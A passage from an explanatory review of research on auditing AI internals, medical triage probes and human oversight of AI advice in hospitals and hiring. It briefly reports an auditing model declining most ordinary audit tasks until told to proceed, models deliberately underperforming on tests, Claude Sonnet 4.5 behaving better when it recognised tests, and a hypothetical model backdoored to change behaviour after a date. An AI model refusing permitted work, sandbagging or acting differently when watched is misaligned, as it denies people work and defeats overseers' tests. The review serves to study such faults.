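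Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 game by Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access, or questioning a model only from outside, was also not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

### When the weights add something

A tool that examines a model's internals can look useful only because the model was questioned poorly, when better questions might have revealed the same fault. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment in *Pando* to separate the tool's own contribution from the effect of poor questioning. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule that depended on one to four of ten listed facts. They also trained some of the models to explain the rule correctly and others to give a false explanation, and did not train the rest to explain it.

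An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with extra information, and had to predict the others. The table gives the percentage it predicted correctly.

| Extra information | Models trained to explain truthfully | Models with no training in explanation | Models trained to explain falsely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
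| Relevance patching | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7 | 73.3 | 75.5 |

Relevance patching works backwards through the model to estimate how much each fact contributed to the decision. It was the best internal method, and it helped whether or not the model told the truth. Most of the other internal methods, including sparse autoencoders, added almost nothing. Zhong and colleagues found that these methods' readings mainly reflected which facts were in the input rather than which ones affected the decision.

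They also proved a limit on what any internal tool can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

X is a new case, Y is the model's decision on it, D is the set of decisions already seen, V is the model's explanation and W is the tool's output. The quantity I measures how much W reveals about Y that D, V and X do not. If a truthful explanation already gives the whole rule, I is zero and the tool cannot improve the best possible prediction.

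The agent in this experiment could not choose its ten examples. A tester who could change one fact at a time and see how the answer changed would learn much of what relevance patching shows. The method's advantage was also largest with the fewest examples, at about 10 points when there were only three. Access to the internals may therefore have made up for a shortage of tests.

Experiments with plentiful tests support this reading. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted relationships in small neural networks that predicted deaths among simulated patients with bleeding around the brain, then had GPT-6 Astra audit the networks. When it could run calculations, GPT-6 Astra found the planted relationships in all 39 runs, on networks with up to 38,401 weights. It did as well with only the networks' predictions as with their weights. Without a calculator, it declined 17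 of 21 audit and repair tasks under a one-line instruction, but none of 24 when told to make reasonable assumptions and continue.

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, the same researchers then tested models trained on data from real patients in a stroke trial. GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs using only the models' predictions. For the two networks that it also audited with the weights, its descriptions were barely more accurate (R² of 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without).

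A hospital could run an audit like this if its licence allowed enough queries, but it would have to sort through many false or trivial reports. Of the 1,089 reported problems that the researchers could check, 60 per cent failed a predefined test. Most of those were real but small, but 15 per cent of all 1,089 described something the researchers couldn't find in the model. The auditor also reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on models with no planted flaw. The auditor's prompt listed the three kinds of problem to look for, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would find unexpected kinds.

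These prediction models had at most 25 inputs, so testing them widely is feasible. A language model accepts any text, and nobody can try every prompt. The results therefore apply more readily to a simple risk score than to a ward alarm built on a general-purpose model.

In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) tested versions of Llama 3.1 8B on medical questions. They planted biases in the models, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients, and had an AI agent audit 163 of the models. All three tools that used the models' internals helped the agent find the racial bias. But one of these tools, which steered the model towards honesty, made the audit worse when the bias was towards aggressive treatment of young patients. Questioning alone worked best on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning.

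Wang and colleagues also give a reason for caution about the *Pando* results. They retrained 80 of those models because the originals had lost some of their general ability. The logit lens, an internal method that reads intermediate activations as if they were the model's final output, had looked nearly useless, but it improved most on the models whose general ability recovered most. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a tool can fail because the test model is damaged in ways that a commercial model would not be.

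Internal methods sometimes find problems that ordinary tests miss. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026), researchers changed a model's internal representation of a concept and measured how its predictions shifted. This often revealed substantial bias where standard changes to the input showed little. A different way of changing the input also detected the bias, which confirmed the internal result but showed that a better external test could have found the problem too.

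### Detecting a hazard without acting on it

Even when researchers can read useful information from a model, they may be unable to make the model use it. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied this in medical triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. They gave models 400 patient messages and notes and asked whether each contained a hazard and what to do about it. A physician wrote 200 of these, and the other 200 were real messages from patients in Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Physicians judged that 144 contained a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction or a risk of suicide.

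Qwen 2.5 7B, a general language model, detected 65 of the 144 hazards (45 per cent). Steerling-8B, which passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts that users can adjust, detected 51 (35 per cent).

Basu and colleagues then fitted linear probes to Qwen's activations. The best probe had an AUROC of 98.2 per cent, which is the chance that it would score a randomly chosen hazard higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. They subtracted Qwen's 45 per cent detection rate from this figure and reported a "knowledge-action gap" of 53 percentage points.

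That figure overstates the gap. AUROC measures how well a score ranks cases, while the detection rate is the share of hazards caught at one cut-off, so the difference between them has no clear meaning. The researchers also identified Qwen's detections by searching its answers for fixed phrases, which missed advice such as contacting "the patient's healthcare provider". With a better search, the detection rate rose to 73 per cent and the gap fell to 25 points.

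The probe may also have had an easy task. Physicians' invented cases supplied 132 of the 144 hazards, while real messages supplied 188 of the 256 harmless cases. A classifier that recognised only where a case came from would therefore reach an AUROC of

(132/144)(188/256) + ½[(132/144)(68/256) + (12/144)(188/256)] ≈ 0.83.

The first term covers pairs that such a classifier would rank correctly, and the second gives half credit for pairs from the same source. The actual probe did much better than 0.83, but differences in writing style could have helped it. A probe on the first layer reached 0.96, before the model had done most of its processing. Much of what the researchers call the model's knowledge may be information that is easy to extract from the text.

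Qwen still missed at least a quarter of the hazards, so the attempts to correct it remain informative. The researchers tried four approaches while the models were running, without retraining them:

- In Steerling, they changed the values of the concepts most associated with each type of hazard.
- In Qwen, they used a sparse autoencoder to find 3,695 features associated with hazards, and fixed the top 20 at the levels typical of correct detections.
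- They changed Qwen's activations at layer 22 in the direction that separated detected hazards from missed ones. They call this activation patching.
- They steered Qwen in a similar direction at layer 23, where the probe had worked best.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |
| Steerling, random concepts | 26 of 85 (31%) | 29 of 47 (62%) |
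| Qwen, hazard features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, activation patching at its strongest | 16 of 79 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
| Qwen, steering at its strongest | 19 of 79 (24%) | 4 of 65 (6%) |

The Steerling figures cover only the physician-written cases, where changing the hazard concepts did no better than changing random ones. Steering Qwen was the most successful method and would raise the number of detected hazards from 65 to 80. At a tenth of that strength, steering corrected five missed hazards but lost five that Qwen had previously detected.

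The researchers ran out of computing time before they could compare the strongest steering with a random direction. At half the strength, a random direction corrected three hazards and lost nine, which suggests that the chosen direction mattered. They report the effects of steering only on cases with hazards, but a hospital would also need to know how many harmless messages steering turned into false alarms.

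### Why finding a fault does not repair it

Researchers train a probe with the correct answers, so it can pick up information that the model doesn't use. Making the model use that information requires changing whatever part of it produces the reply, and the probe doesn't show where that part is.

Basu and colleagues suggest further obstacles. A model may store the same information in several layers, so that later layers cancel a change made in one of them. A decision may also depend on many directions in the activations. The direction they used for steering overlapped only partly with the one that separated hazards from harmless cases. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them. The sparse autoencoder may have failed simply because the researchers trained it on only 62,662 tokens.

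The study also doesn't test retraining the model, which is the repair a developer is best placed to make. Its results cast doubt on quick corrections to a running model, but they don't show that developers can't fix the faults they find. A developer that retrained Qwen on the hazards it missed might do much better, but would then have to check that the new version hadn't become worse at something else.

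Basu and colleagues propose instead using the probe as a monitor that flags cases the model is likely to get wrong and sends them to a person. This avoids the hardest step, changing what the model writes, because the probe only has to detect a dangerous message.

Such a monitor would need both parties, because whoever runs the model has the activations and the hospital knows which messages turned out to be urgent. With a hosted model, either the hospital would have to share those outcomes or the host would have to share the activations. The hospital might do nearly as well with an ordinary classifier that reads the messages directly, given how much a probe could extract at the first layer. Basu and colleagues did not compare the two approaches. Doing so would show whether access to the internals was worth arranging.

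### Internal evidence in release decisions

Developers already examine models' internals before release. Orgad and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 safety audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which included an analysis of the model's activations. One concern was that the model behaved well in tests because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal representations connected with that recognition, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. This evidence seems to have affected how far Anthropic could trust its behavioural tests, but not its decision to release the model.

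In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue that internal evidence should inform decisions about whether a model may be used, but not settle them. The fallacy is to demand that people understand how a model works before anyone may use it. They point out that society licenses surgeons without a theory of how surgeons' brains work, and relies on exams, monitoring, liability and the power to withdraw a licence.

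They also argue that approval should cover a specific use rather than a model in general, because AI can be good at one task and poor at a similar one. In a field experiment they cite, AI improved consultants' work on many tasks, but on one complex task, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution.

Konrad and colleagues would judge each use on six components:

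1. **Domain coverage:** how much of the actual use falls within the approved purpose.
2. **Verifier strength:** whether someone can check the outputs, by formal proof, by observation or through an institution.
3. **Monitoring maturity:** whether anyone would detect failures and drift after release.
4. **Accountability clarity:** whether a named party is responsible.
5. **Contestability:** whether affected people can get reasons and appeal.
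6. **Revocation readiness:** whether there are triggers and procedures, set in advance, for restricting or withdrawing the system.

Each component scores 1 if it is present and sufficiently documented, and 0 if it is not. The overall result is the lowest score,

VC = min(v₁, v₂, …, v₆),

so a single 0 blocks approval. A hospital with excellent test results for its alarm could not use them to make up for having no way to switch it off.

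The rule would block AI in all five fields that Konrad and colleagues rate, if a "low" rating counted as 0. They rate the rules in each field as high, medium or low on each component, and every field has at least one "low": medicine and credit on monitoring, employment on revocation, self-driving vehicles and infrastructure on contestability, and criminal justice on four of the six components. The ratings describe the rules in each field rather than individual systems, so a hospital that did its own monitoring could still pass. But the paper doesn't specify how much monitoring is enough, and the result could depend heavily on who decides.

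The comparison with surgeons is also weak because a surgeon's bad habit harms only that surgeon's patients, while a fault in a widely used model can appear in hundreds of hospitals on the same day. Monitoring may then detect the fault only after it has done a great deal of harm. A model trained to behave differently after a certain date could pass every check of its specific use before that date.

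Konrad and colleagues partly accept this objection. They agree that inspecting internals may be the most direct way to detect deceptive objectives, and call it necessary where no other signal is reliable. Part of their case against relying on it beyond that is weaker than they suggest. Basu's 53-point gap compares the probe with Qwen's uncorrected answers, but they cite it as a gap between detecting hazards and correcting the output. The modest results of steering would have supported their point better.

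None of the EU and US rules described earlier requires anyone to understand a model's mechanism before using it. In practice, the proposal would therefore add demands for monitoring, appeals and withdrawal more than it would remove an existing barrier. The organisation that builds the model into its work would have to meet many of these demands, and would still need information from the developer to do so.

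### Making internal evidence checkable

When a developer offers evidence from a model's internals, someone else has to be able to judge it. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how neural networks carried out the same task. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods produced results that could not be compared directly. An auditor who had read only one of the first two studies could have approved a wrong explanation.

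Small choices can cause such disagreements. In the usual form of activation patching, researchers take an activation from a run on a normal prompt and insert it into a run on an altered prompt. They then calculate

Δ(k) = F(altered run with part k restored) − F(altered run),

where F measures the behaviour of interest. A large Δ(k) suggests that part k matters. But a different altered prompt can change the result, and measuring F in probabilities instead of the model's raw scores can change which parts rank highest.

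Lan and colleagues want researchers to develop shared standards on a public platform where they can also post replications, criticisms and failed experiments. Early examples of these standards include testing an explanation on new kinds of data, reporting cases where it fails, running the same method on a random model, and confirming correlations by intervening in the model.

Basu's team intervened in the models and used random controls, but these standards would still have helped. A rule about new kinds of data would have prompted the team to report the probe's results separately for invented and real cases, and a rule about controls would have exposed the missing comparison at the strongest steering. Readers could then have judged more easily how far to rely on the 98.2 per cent figure.

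Some researchers object that standards would restrict a young field. Lan and colleagues reply that the rules should be minimal and open to revision, and they warn against trusting an audit system before people have tested it in practice. Their platform does not yet have users, and they acknowledge that testing the largest models exhaustively may cost too much. Outside auditors would also need access to the model to repeat a developer's work.

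Even with sound methods, a developer could correctly describe a mechanism that has no bearing on patients. Orgad and colleagues would therefore judge interpretability research by the decisions it improves, and compare it with simpler methods such as prompting and fine-tuning. By that test, a vendor that claimed to have removed the ward alarm's reliance on extra blood tests should show that the alarm now detects deterioration in patients who had no extra tests ordered. The hospital could check this against its own records without seeing the model's weights.

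## Experiments on human oversight of AI decisions

The deployer's share of the responsibility rests on the assumption that a person who checks an AI system's output will notice when it is wrong. Researchers test this by giving some people advice that the researchers know is wrong or biased, then comparing their decisions with those of people who got better advice or none.

The main worry is automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two resulting errors. A nurse who treats a healthy patient because of a false alert makes an error of commission, and one who overlooks a sick patient because no alarm sounded makes an error of omission. People also reject good advice, which researchers call disuse or algorithm aversion. According to *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026), controlled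 studies of AI second opinions have found that disuse is more common and more serious than over-reliance. Telling overseers to be suspicious is therefore not enough, because they also need to recognize good advice.

### Biased advice in hiring and lending

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The researchers first had 528 members of the public do timed sums and decide how much borrowed money to repay. They used the results to train "generic" models, which used applicants' gender and nationality, and "fair" models, which did not.

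Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs of these applicants, with advice from a fair model, advice from a generic model or no advice. The researchers told people with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They paid each professional according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

The professionals followed the generic model, which was discriminatory, as readily as the fair one. They slightly favoured women without AI, favoured men with the generic model, and favoured neither with the fair model. The fair model did not remove their preference for Germans.

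The overseers often went against the model's advice, though. Even when the model rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion. The overseers let some of the model's bias through and also rejected much of its useful advice.

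The payment may partly explain this. The generic models predicted performance better than the fair ones, so a professional who rejected their advice on principle could expect to lose money. Real employers can create the same conflict. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said they saw their role as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines.

People followed biased advice much more closely in an experiment reported in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025). The 528 online participants had four minutes to pick three of five job candidates. Four candidates had equally good CVs; two were White and two came from one other racial group. The fifth was clearly unqualified. The table shows how often participants chose mostly White candidates for high-status jobs.

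| AI recommendations | Share favouring White candidates | Participants choosing mostly White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely biased towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Even participants who called the AI's recommendations poor often shifted towards them. But the four good candidates were equally qualified, so following the AI was an easy way to break a tie, and no single choice was a mistake. Because the harm appears only across many choices, a recruiter filling one vacancy could hardly have noticed the moderate bias, but an employer could have noticed it by comparing selection rates across hundreds of vacancies.

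### Doctors given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in mid-2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

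Physicians whose AI recommendations were all correct scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, while those whose recommendations contained errors in three cases scored 73.3 per cent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole difference came from the three cases with errors, it would be about 28 points on those cases. Physicians could choose whether to use the AI, and about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician.

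The trial had no group working without AI, so part of the difference may come from one group losing the benefit of correct advice on three cases. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that did include this comparison. Wrong AI advice lowered accuracy significantly below the level people reached without AI.

Experienced reviewers are less likely to be misled by wrong AI suggestions, but they still often are. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5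 per cent among very experienced ones.

### Whether explanations help people reject bad advice

If a system gives reasons, an overseer might be able to spot a bad one. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this with 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases from text and images. One group had no AI. The other groups saw either GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

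Accuracy was highest in the group that saw step-by-step reasoning. It was 12.2 points higher than without AI (95 per cent confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points higher than with the diagnosis alone. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors.

Their figures on wrong diagnoses don't support that conclusion very well. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses 30 per cent of the time, about the same as those who saw only a diagnosis (25 to 31 per cent). The reasoning seems to have helped mainly by making radiologists more willing to accept correct diagnoses. The model was also right slightly more often when it wrote out its reasoning (80 per cent of cases against 75). Among cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format, the benefit was no longer significant.

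Radiologists did worse when they saw the ranked list. They adopted the model's first choice in 63 to 80 per cent of the cases where that choice was wrong, perhaps because a list of five options looked complete.

Other studies have had similar results. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* cites a 2023 randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which standard explanations did not protect clinicians from biased predictions. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing physicians the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect of its biased answers, although the estimates are very imprecise.

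*Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone, which may explain the mixed results. For example, an explanation that points to a shadow on a scan gives a radiologist something to look at, but a fluent argument for a rare disease may take as long to check as making the diagnosis from scratch.

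### Conditions that make oversight more effective

A warning about a particular case seems to work better than a general one. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such warnings in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, with 72 AI-trained physicians and six cases, three of which came with deliberately wrong recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a score and a traffic light for each recommendation. The researchers based the scores and traffic lights on ratings by three other language models. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

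The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. It may also overstate how well the method works, because errors that researchers inserted are probably easier for other models to detect than errors that all the models tend to make.

Another common proposal is to ask people to decide before they see the AI's answer, and *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared this order with the reverse among 70 US clinicians. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 per cent, those who answered first scored 82 per cent after seeing the AI's answer, and clinicians without AI scored 75 per cent. The difference between the two orders was not significant.

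The AI in this trial was usually right and the researchers planted no errors, so the result is weak evidence about which order protects better against bad advice. The trial did expose a design problem, because the AI apparently anchored on the answer it was supposed to check. In a sample of cases, the AI's diagnoses included all three of the clinician's 48 per cent of the time when the clinician answered first, but only 3 per cent of the time when the AI did. A vendor can prevent this by hiding the clinician's answer from the model until the model has given its own, but a hospital may be unable to make that change.

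The evidence on training and time pressure is weaker. The physicians in Pakistan still made errors after 20 hours of training, but all of them had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, describes earlier findings on time pressure as inconsistent and suggests that the effect of time pressure depends on the task.

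None of these trials varied how much authority people had to override the system. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed asked for clearer guidance on when to override it, and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that rules should require a demonstrated ability to override a system, and that overseers need regular practice working without it. Some evidence for the need to practice comes from a 2025 study, cited in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, in which endoscopists became worse at detecting abnormalities unaided after routinely working with AI.

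### When checking makes an accurate system worse

Overseers can also introduce errors. Let e be the share of the system's recommendations that are wrong, r the share of those that the overseer replaces with the right answer, and w the share of correct recommendations that the overseer replaces with a wrong one. Oversight changes accuracy by

er − (1 − e)w.

In the step-by-step group of Spitzer's trial, the model's diagnoses were wrong in 20 per cent of cases, and the radiologists rejected between 6 and 9 per cent of its correct diagnoses. If they rejected 8 per cent, they had to correct at least 32 per cent of the wrong diagnoses to match the model's own accuracy. They apparently corrected fewer, since the model alone outperformed every group. They rejected about 70 per cent of its wrong diagnoses but must often have replaced them with other wrong ones.

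If the system is wrong only 5 per cent of the time and w stays the same, the overseer would have to correct 152 per cent of the errors to break even, which is impossible. This is not a general argument for removing the overseer, because people may reject less advice as a system improves, and preventing one missed emergency may be worth several false alarms. Still, a deployer should find out both numbers before assuming that a human check makes the system safer.

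### How far the experiments apply to daily work

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence comes from fixed written cases or structured tasks. A nurse on a ward can examine the patient, ask a colleague or wait an hour, so real overseers may catch errors that people in experiments miss. But real overseers also get interrupted and may see hundreds of alerts a week.

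The trials also planted errors in 30 to 50 per cent of the relevant cases, while a system that hospitals would buy should be wrong much less often. Rarer errors do less total harm but may be harder to notice, because long periods of good advice give people reason to stop checking. Kaya and Bogers (2026) report that there are still few studies comparing the fairness of human, AI and combined hiring decisions.

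The experiments are therefore good evidence that trained professionals can miss a system's errors, but their percentages don't predict what will happen in a given hospital or bank. Oversight sometimes works. An article in The Parliament Magazine mentions child-welfare workers who corrected an algorithm's bad advice, though it otherwise argues that people are often poor supervisors of AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

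### What oversight records can miss

The EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that providers control only some causes of the bias, namely the interface and the instructions. Deployers control the workload, the training and the choice of overseers, but the Act doesn't mention automation bias in their duties. Laux and Ruschemeier think deployers should have to address the causes they control, and that the Act can plausibly be read to require this.

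They also warn that providers may treat giving notice as enough to meet the duty. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment received a notice that the generic model could lead them to discriminate, but the model still influenced their choices.

A record that a nurse accepted an alert looks the same whether she examined the patient or just clicked a button, so a hospital could have complete records of oversight that catches very few errors. Laux and Ruschemeier say a single decision will rarely prove automation bias, though experts could look for signs of inattention in the timing of many decisions.

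The hospital could estimate r and w if its records included the nurse's own judgement, entered before she saw the alert, and what later happened to the patient. Everett and colleagues could do this because they had clinicians' answers from before and after the clinicians saw the AI's output. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36 per cent of cases and fell in 8 per cent.

However, better records don't help the nurse decide which alerts to doubt. She needs to know if the ward alarm is unreliable for patients who have had no extra blood tests, and the vendor or the model's developer is best placed to find out. If neither has looked for this fault, the hospital has appointed her to watch for a failure that nobody has described to her.

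### Testing the overseer and the system together

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, accept that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people have responsibility without the means to prevent harm. They propose designing the people, technology and organisation together, and judging the result by how much it reduces harm. They divide the work into layers. A radiologist corrects individual reports as they arrive, developers look for drift across many cases and retrain the system, and compliance officers enforce legal and contractual duties. The person checking individual cases then does not have to catch faults that show up only across many cases, like the bias in Wilson's experiment.

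An organisation can measure whether such a design works. For the ward alarm, testers could replay stored patient records to nurses, include some alerts the testers know to be wrong, and compare how well the nurses alone, the alarm alone and the two together perform. They would use stored records because planting false alerts on a live ward would put patients at risk.

The vendor would have to run the first version of the experiment before sale, because it controls the interface and can still redesign it. It could recruit nurses from several hospitals, but it can't reproduce each customer's staffing and workload. Each hospital would therefore have to repeat the experiment with its own staff, using a replay mode and examples of known failures, both supplied by the vendor.

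A single hospital would get only a rough estimate. If ten nurses each saw five planted errors and caught half of them overall, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 36 to 64 per cent, assuming the answers were independent. The actual interval would be wider because one nurse's answers tend to resemble each other. Hospitals could get a more precise estimate by pooling their results, which the vendor is well placed to organise.

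Neither vendors nor hospitals have much commercial reason to start testing human oversight. A vendor might learn that its product does worse with a nurse than in its published tests, and a hospital might create evidence that its safeguard doesn't work. In *Human Oversight of AI Done Right*, a summary of a policy brief from the German economic research institute ZEW, the economist Johannes Walter proposes writing empirical tests of human oversight into the AI Act. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act's existing demand for "effective" oversight means little unless someone checks whether measures against automation bias work. They want the Act's technical standards to refer to current research on automation bias, which would give vendors and hospitals a common basis for designing the test.

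## How far deployers monitor systems in use

Most US hospitals that use predictive AI say they check at least some of it on their own patients. In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a report for the federal government, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) analysed hospitals' answers to an annual American Hospital Association survey. In 2024, 71 per cent of hospitals with predictive AI had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy, and 57 per cent had done so for bias, such as different error rates for patients of different races. Fifty-eight per cent evaluated or monitored all or most of their models after putting them into use.

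Counting hospitals that checked only some or a few of their models raises these figures to 82, 74 and 79 per cent. Most of the others answered "don't know", so very few reported checking nothing. But the survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT. If that person doesn't know whether anyone monitors the models, the hospital may be slow to act on a bad result.

The survey gives little information about the quality of the checks. A hospital that tested a model once after installing it could give the same answer as one that tests it every week. About half of the hospitals responded, and nobody verified their answers.

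An earlier analysis by Paige Nong and colleagues, published in *Health Affairs* in January 2025, used the 2023 survey. *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) reports that it found 65 per cent of 2,425 hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61 per cent evaluated the models for accuracy and 44 per cent for bias. These figures are close to Chang's 2023 figures for hospitals that checked all or most of their models (63 and 44 per cent), so Nong's probably leave out hospitals that checked only a few.

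### Which hospitals check their models

Hospitals' answers vary widely with their resources. The table gives Chang and colleagues' figures for the percentage of each group of hospitals that checked all or most of their models in 2024. Critical access hospitals are very small and usually remote.

| Type of hospital | Accuracy | Bias | Evaluation or monitoring in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41 | 31 | 38 |
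| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76 | 62 | 62 |
| Critical access | 59 | 47 | 47 |
| Not critical access | 74 | 60 | 61 |
| Uses the leading vendor's health records | 80 | 64 | 63 |
| Uses another vendor's health records | 52 | 45 | 49 |

The wording of the question may explain part of the gap between independent hospitals and the rest. It covered evaluations that used data from "your hospital or health system", so a hospital in a large group could count a test that used data from another member's patients. Such a test might miss a problem specific to the hospital's own wards, although sharing the work is an advantage of belonging to a group.

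Hospitals that build their own models are more likely to test them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Nong told McDill that hospitals with fewer resources buy models "off the shelf", and that developers may have designed these for very different patients. If so, the hospitals with the most reason to test models locally are the least likely to do so. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists possible reasons Nong's team gave for not testing, including cost, a lack of technical skill or financial incentive, and a belief that testing isn't required.

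A smaller survey by the market-research firm Black Book also suggests a shortage of money. The firm questioned 182 hospital leaders in late 2025, and 80 per cent found it hard to verify vendors' claims about AI without formal governance. Advisory Board (2025) reports that the median hospital planned to spend 4.2 per cent of its 2026 budget for IT quality or safety on AI governance and safety. The median was 6.8 per cent at large health systems and 2.3 per cent at small hospitals, whose budgets are presumably also smaller.

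Hospitals also have more to monitor than they did when they answered these questions about testing. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 77 per cent of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32 per cent a year earlier. Hospitals that used any AI applied it to an average of nine of the 16 tasks the researchers listed. The most common task was writing notes from recordings of appointments. A hospital can't measure errors in these notes by comparing them with what happened to the patient afterwards, as it can with a risk score.

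### The Epic sepsis model

A local check revealed the best-known failure of a widely used hospital model. Epic, the leading US vendor of electronic health records, supplied a model that warned staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the model on their own hospital's patients.

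*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) reports that the sepsis model missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18 per cent of all hospitalised patients. About 7 per cent of the hospital stays in the Michigan study involved sepsis, so only about one alert in eight was correct. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* gives the model's AUROC as 0.63, far below the advertised performance and not much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

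In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model. Epic changed the definition of when sepsis begins, advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it, and made the model depend less on whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics. That dependence resembles the invented ward alarm's reliance on extra blood tests.

The Michigan researchers could show that the model performed badly without seeing its internals, because they had its scores and their patients' outcomes. Epic was the one that could redesign it. The case therefore supports having different organisations check a model's internals and monitor its use, but the findings reached Epic and its other customers late. Many hospitals were already using the model when the study appeared, and few of them had a research team that could have done such a study.

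However, one hospital's result may not apply elsewhere. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), a review of 25 earlier reviews, cites evidence that performance varied markedly between hospitals. Epic's advice to train the model locally fits that finding, but hospitals that follow it take on more of a developer's work.

### What public records show about monitoring

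Records on medical devices contain little evidence that manufacturers study their AI products after sale. Konrad and colleagues cite a 2024 scoping review by Muralidharan and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine*, which found that only 9.0 per cent of documents on FDA-approved AI devices contained a prospective post-market study. Such a study would follow a device's performance in use after the study begins.

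The 9.0 per cent figure measures disclosure, so the true share of devices that manufacturers monitor could be higher or lower. *Artificial intelligence in cardiology* describes what appears to be the same review, which used the public summaries of the evidence behind each authorisation. It covered 692 devices authorised between 1995 and 2023, of which 9.0 per cent is about 62. Because these summaries accompany the decision to let a device onto the market, they would mostly describe planned studies. A manufacturer could monitor its device without mentioning this in the summary, or promise a study and never finish it.

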